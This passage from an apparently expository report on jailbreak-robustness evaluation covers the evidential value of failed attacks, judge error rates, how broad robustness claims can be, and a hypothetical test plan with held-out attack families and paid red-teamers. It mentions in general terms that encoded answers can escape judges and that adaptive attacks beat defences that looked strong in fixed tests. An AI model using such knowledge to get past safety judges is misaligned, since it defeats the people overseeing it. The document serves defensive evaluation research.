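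where q₁ is the attack's chance of success against an unsafe model and q₀ is its chance against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so one failed attack makes it nine times more likely than before, in terms of odds, that the model is safe. If both are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the failed attack provides no evidence. A standard benchmark prompt might succeed 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.05% on a safe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 such prompts to match the single attack in the first example. The rates are illustrative, but they show why a few families that reliably beat ordinary models are worth more than thousands of prompts that hardly beat any.

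The problems a judge causes depend on how many attacks succeed. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch 90% of real successes and wrongly flag 30% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a judge flags 45 of them along with 285 failures, so about 14% of its reported jailbreaks are real.

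When a test reports no successful attacks, the main concern is that the judge missed some. If it missed one in six at random, the true upper bound on the attack success rate would be only slightly higher than the calculated one. But a judge that can't read encoded answers might miss every success in one family of attacks, and the model would then appear to resist that family completely. Using three judges would not help if none of them could read the encoded answers.

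### How broad can a claim be?

Researchers disagree over whether testing can support more than a claim about particular attackers who put in a particular amount of effort. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) accepts the more limited claim and proposes using Good–Turing to estimate the risk that an attacker finds a fault the tester missed, provided the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the tester's.

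Evaluators should also state how much access the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat defences that had looked strong in fixed tests, distinguish three levels: the attacker has the whole model, sees only the probabilities behind its output, or sees only the text. A model that resists people using an ordinary chat window might not resist someone with a copy of its weights.

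Kaur's account of what an evaluation must establish also supports only limited claims. A test needs enough data, inputs that represent real use, and some reason to think that success extends beyond the inputs tested. Adding prompts helps only with the amount of data, and there are practical limits even to that. In Kaur's example, a model gives no harmful responses to 100,000 independent prompts, and the result is used to decide between some harm rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, the result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two.

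Cryptography offers a possible precedent for broader guarantees. As Nasr and colleagues note, its formal definitions of security cover every possible attacker within certain computational limits, including those using methods that nobody has invented yet. Broomfield and colleagues also aim for breadth by defining structural safety over whole classes of changes to a request. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of an unseen kind of failure eventually falls to zero as testing continues.

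These hopes are reasonable research aims, but they don't justify broad claims about current models. Li and colleagues assume a stable source of inputs in their proof and don't say how long "eventually" is. A cryptographic guarantee needs a precise definition of what counts as a break, but judges still disagree about which answers are harmful. Even a formal proof covers only what it specifies. Böhme mentions a theft of $31 million in the digital currency Ethereum that exploited a fault in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

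A broader guarantee might be easier if a model lacked the dangerous knowledge, because then no jailbreak could extract it. But jailbreak tests are also poor evidence that a model lacks that knowledge. Kaur points out that a model that can give harmful answers but rarely does is almost as likely to produce none in a test as a model that can't. A single reproduced harmful answer, however, is strong evidence that the model can give them.

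For now, the limited view seems right. Kang and colleagues took it when they said their tests did not guarantee resistance to every conceivable attack. A useful claim of resistance would state the model version, the attackers' access, the number of attempts and the hours spent, so that readers could judge whether the attackers they worry about are stronger than those tested.

### A worked test plan

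A hypothetical team wants to know whether its new method of safety training protects against attack families left out of training, and later whether people can find a way around it. The thresholds and the numbers of people, prompts and hours below are invented.

1. **Choose the families.** Two people who have seen no results independently sort known attacks by how they work. The team picks 12 families on which they agree and removes every example from the training data. This would take some effort, since the MLCommons tree has only 17 mechanisms in total.
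2. **Train three models.** All start from the same model with no earlier safety training. Model A gets ordinary refusal training. Model B gets the new method without the 12 families, and model C gets the new method with them.
3. **Write the prompts.** Each family gets 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, none of which appeared in training. The team prepares every request in plain form and in the attack's form, and allows five attempts at each. All three models receive the same prompts, which makes comparisons between them more precise.
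4. **Judge the answers.** Three different judges see the original request and the answer, but not which model wrote it. People read every answer that any judge flags, plus 100 unflagged answers from each family.
5. **Publish the rules.** The team does this before running the test, and a family counts as having beaten a model if it gets harmful answers to at least five requests that the model always refused in plain form. For subjects where one answer could be disastrous, the threshold is one.

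The published rules say what each result will mean:

| Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Any of the 12 families beats model B | The method fails |
| In any family, model B's refusals of harmless requests are over 10 percentage points higher in the attack's form than in plain form | The method fails, because it may have taught the model to refuse the form |
| Model B misunderstands more than 20 of a family's 100 harmless requests | That family does not count as resisted |
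| A family does not beat model A | That family is too weak to count as resisted |
| People find a harmful answer that all three judges missed | The team fixes the judging and scores every answer again |
| Fewer than nine families count, and none beats model B | The test is inconclusive |

Model C helps explain why model B fails. If a family of attacks succeeds against B but not C, the method can handle that family but needs examples of it. If the family succeeds against both, examples may not be enough.

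If all 12 families count and none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of families that could beat the model is 22%. With nine, it rises to 28%. A weak method can still pass the test. If one family in ten could beat the model, 12 families chosen at random would all fail 28% of the time. If one in five could, they would all fail 7% of the time.

If model B passes, 20 experienced attackers then get 50 paid hours each. They receive a full description of the defence and can see the model's output probabilities. The team pays for each attack that works, and pays more if the two sorters can't match it to a known mechanism. An attack counts as a success if a second person can use it to get harmful answers to at least five of 20 requests that its inventor never saw. One success means the method fails this stage. The end date is fixed, so the team can't stop early or extend the test based on the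 results.

If the method passes both stages with all 12 attack families counted, the team can report that no family beat the model in five attempts per request. It can add that, if the 12 were a random sample, at most 22% of all families would beat the model under the same limit, with 95% confidence. It can also report that 20 informed attackers found no reusable jailbreak in 50 hours each. If the method fails, the team publishes the same measurements and describes the kind of attack that succeeded.
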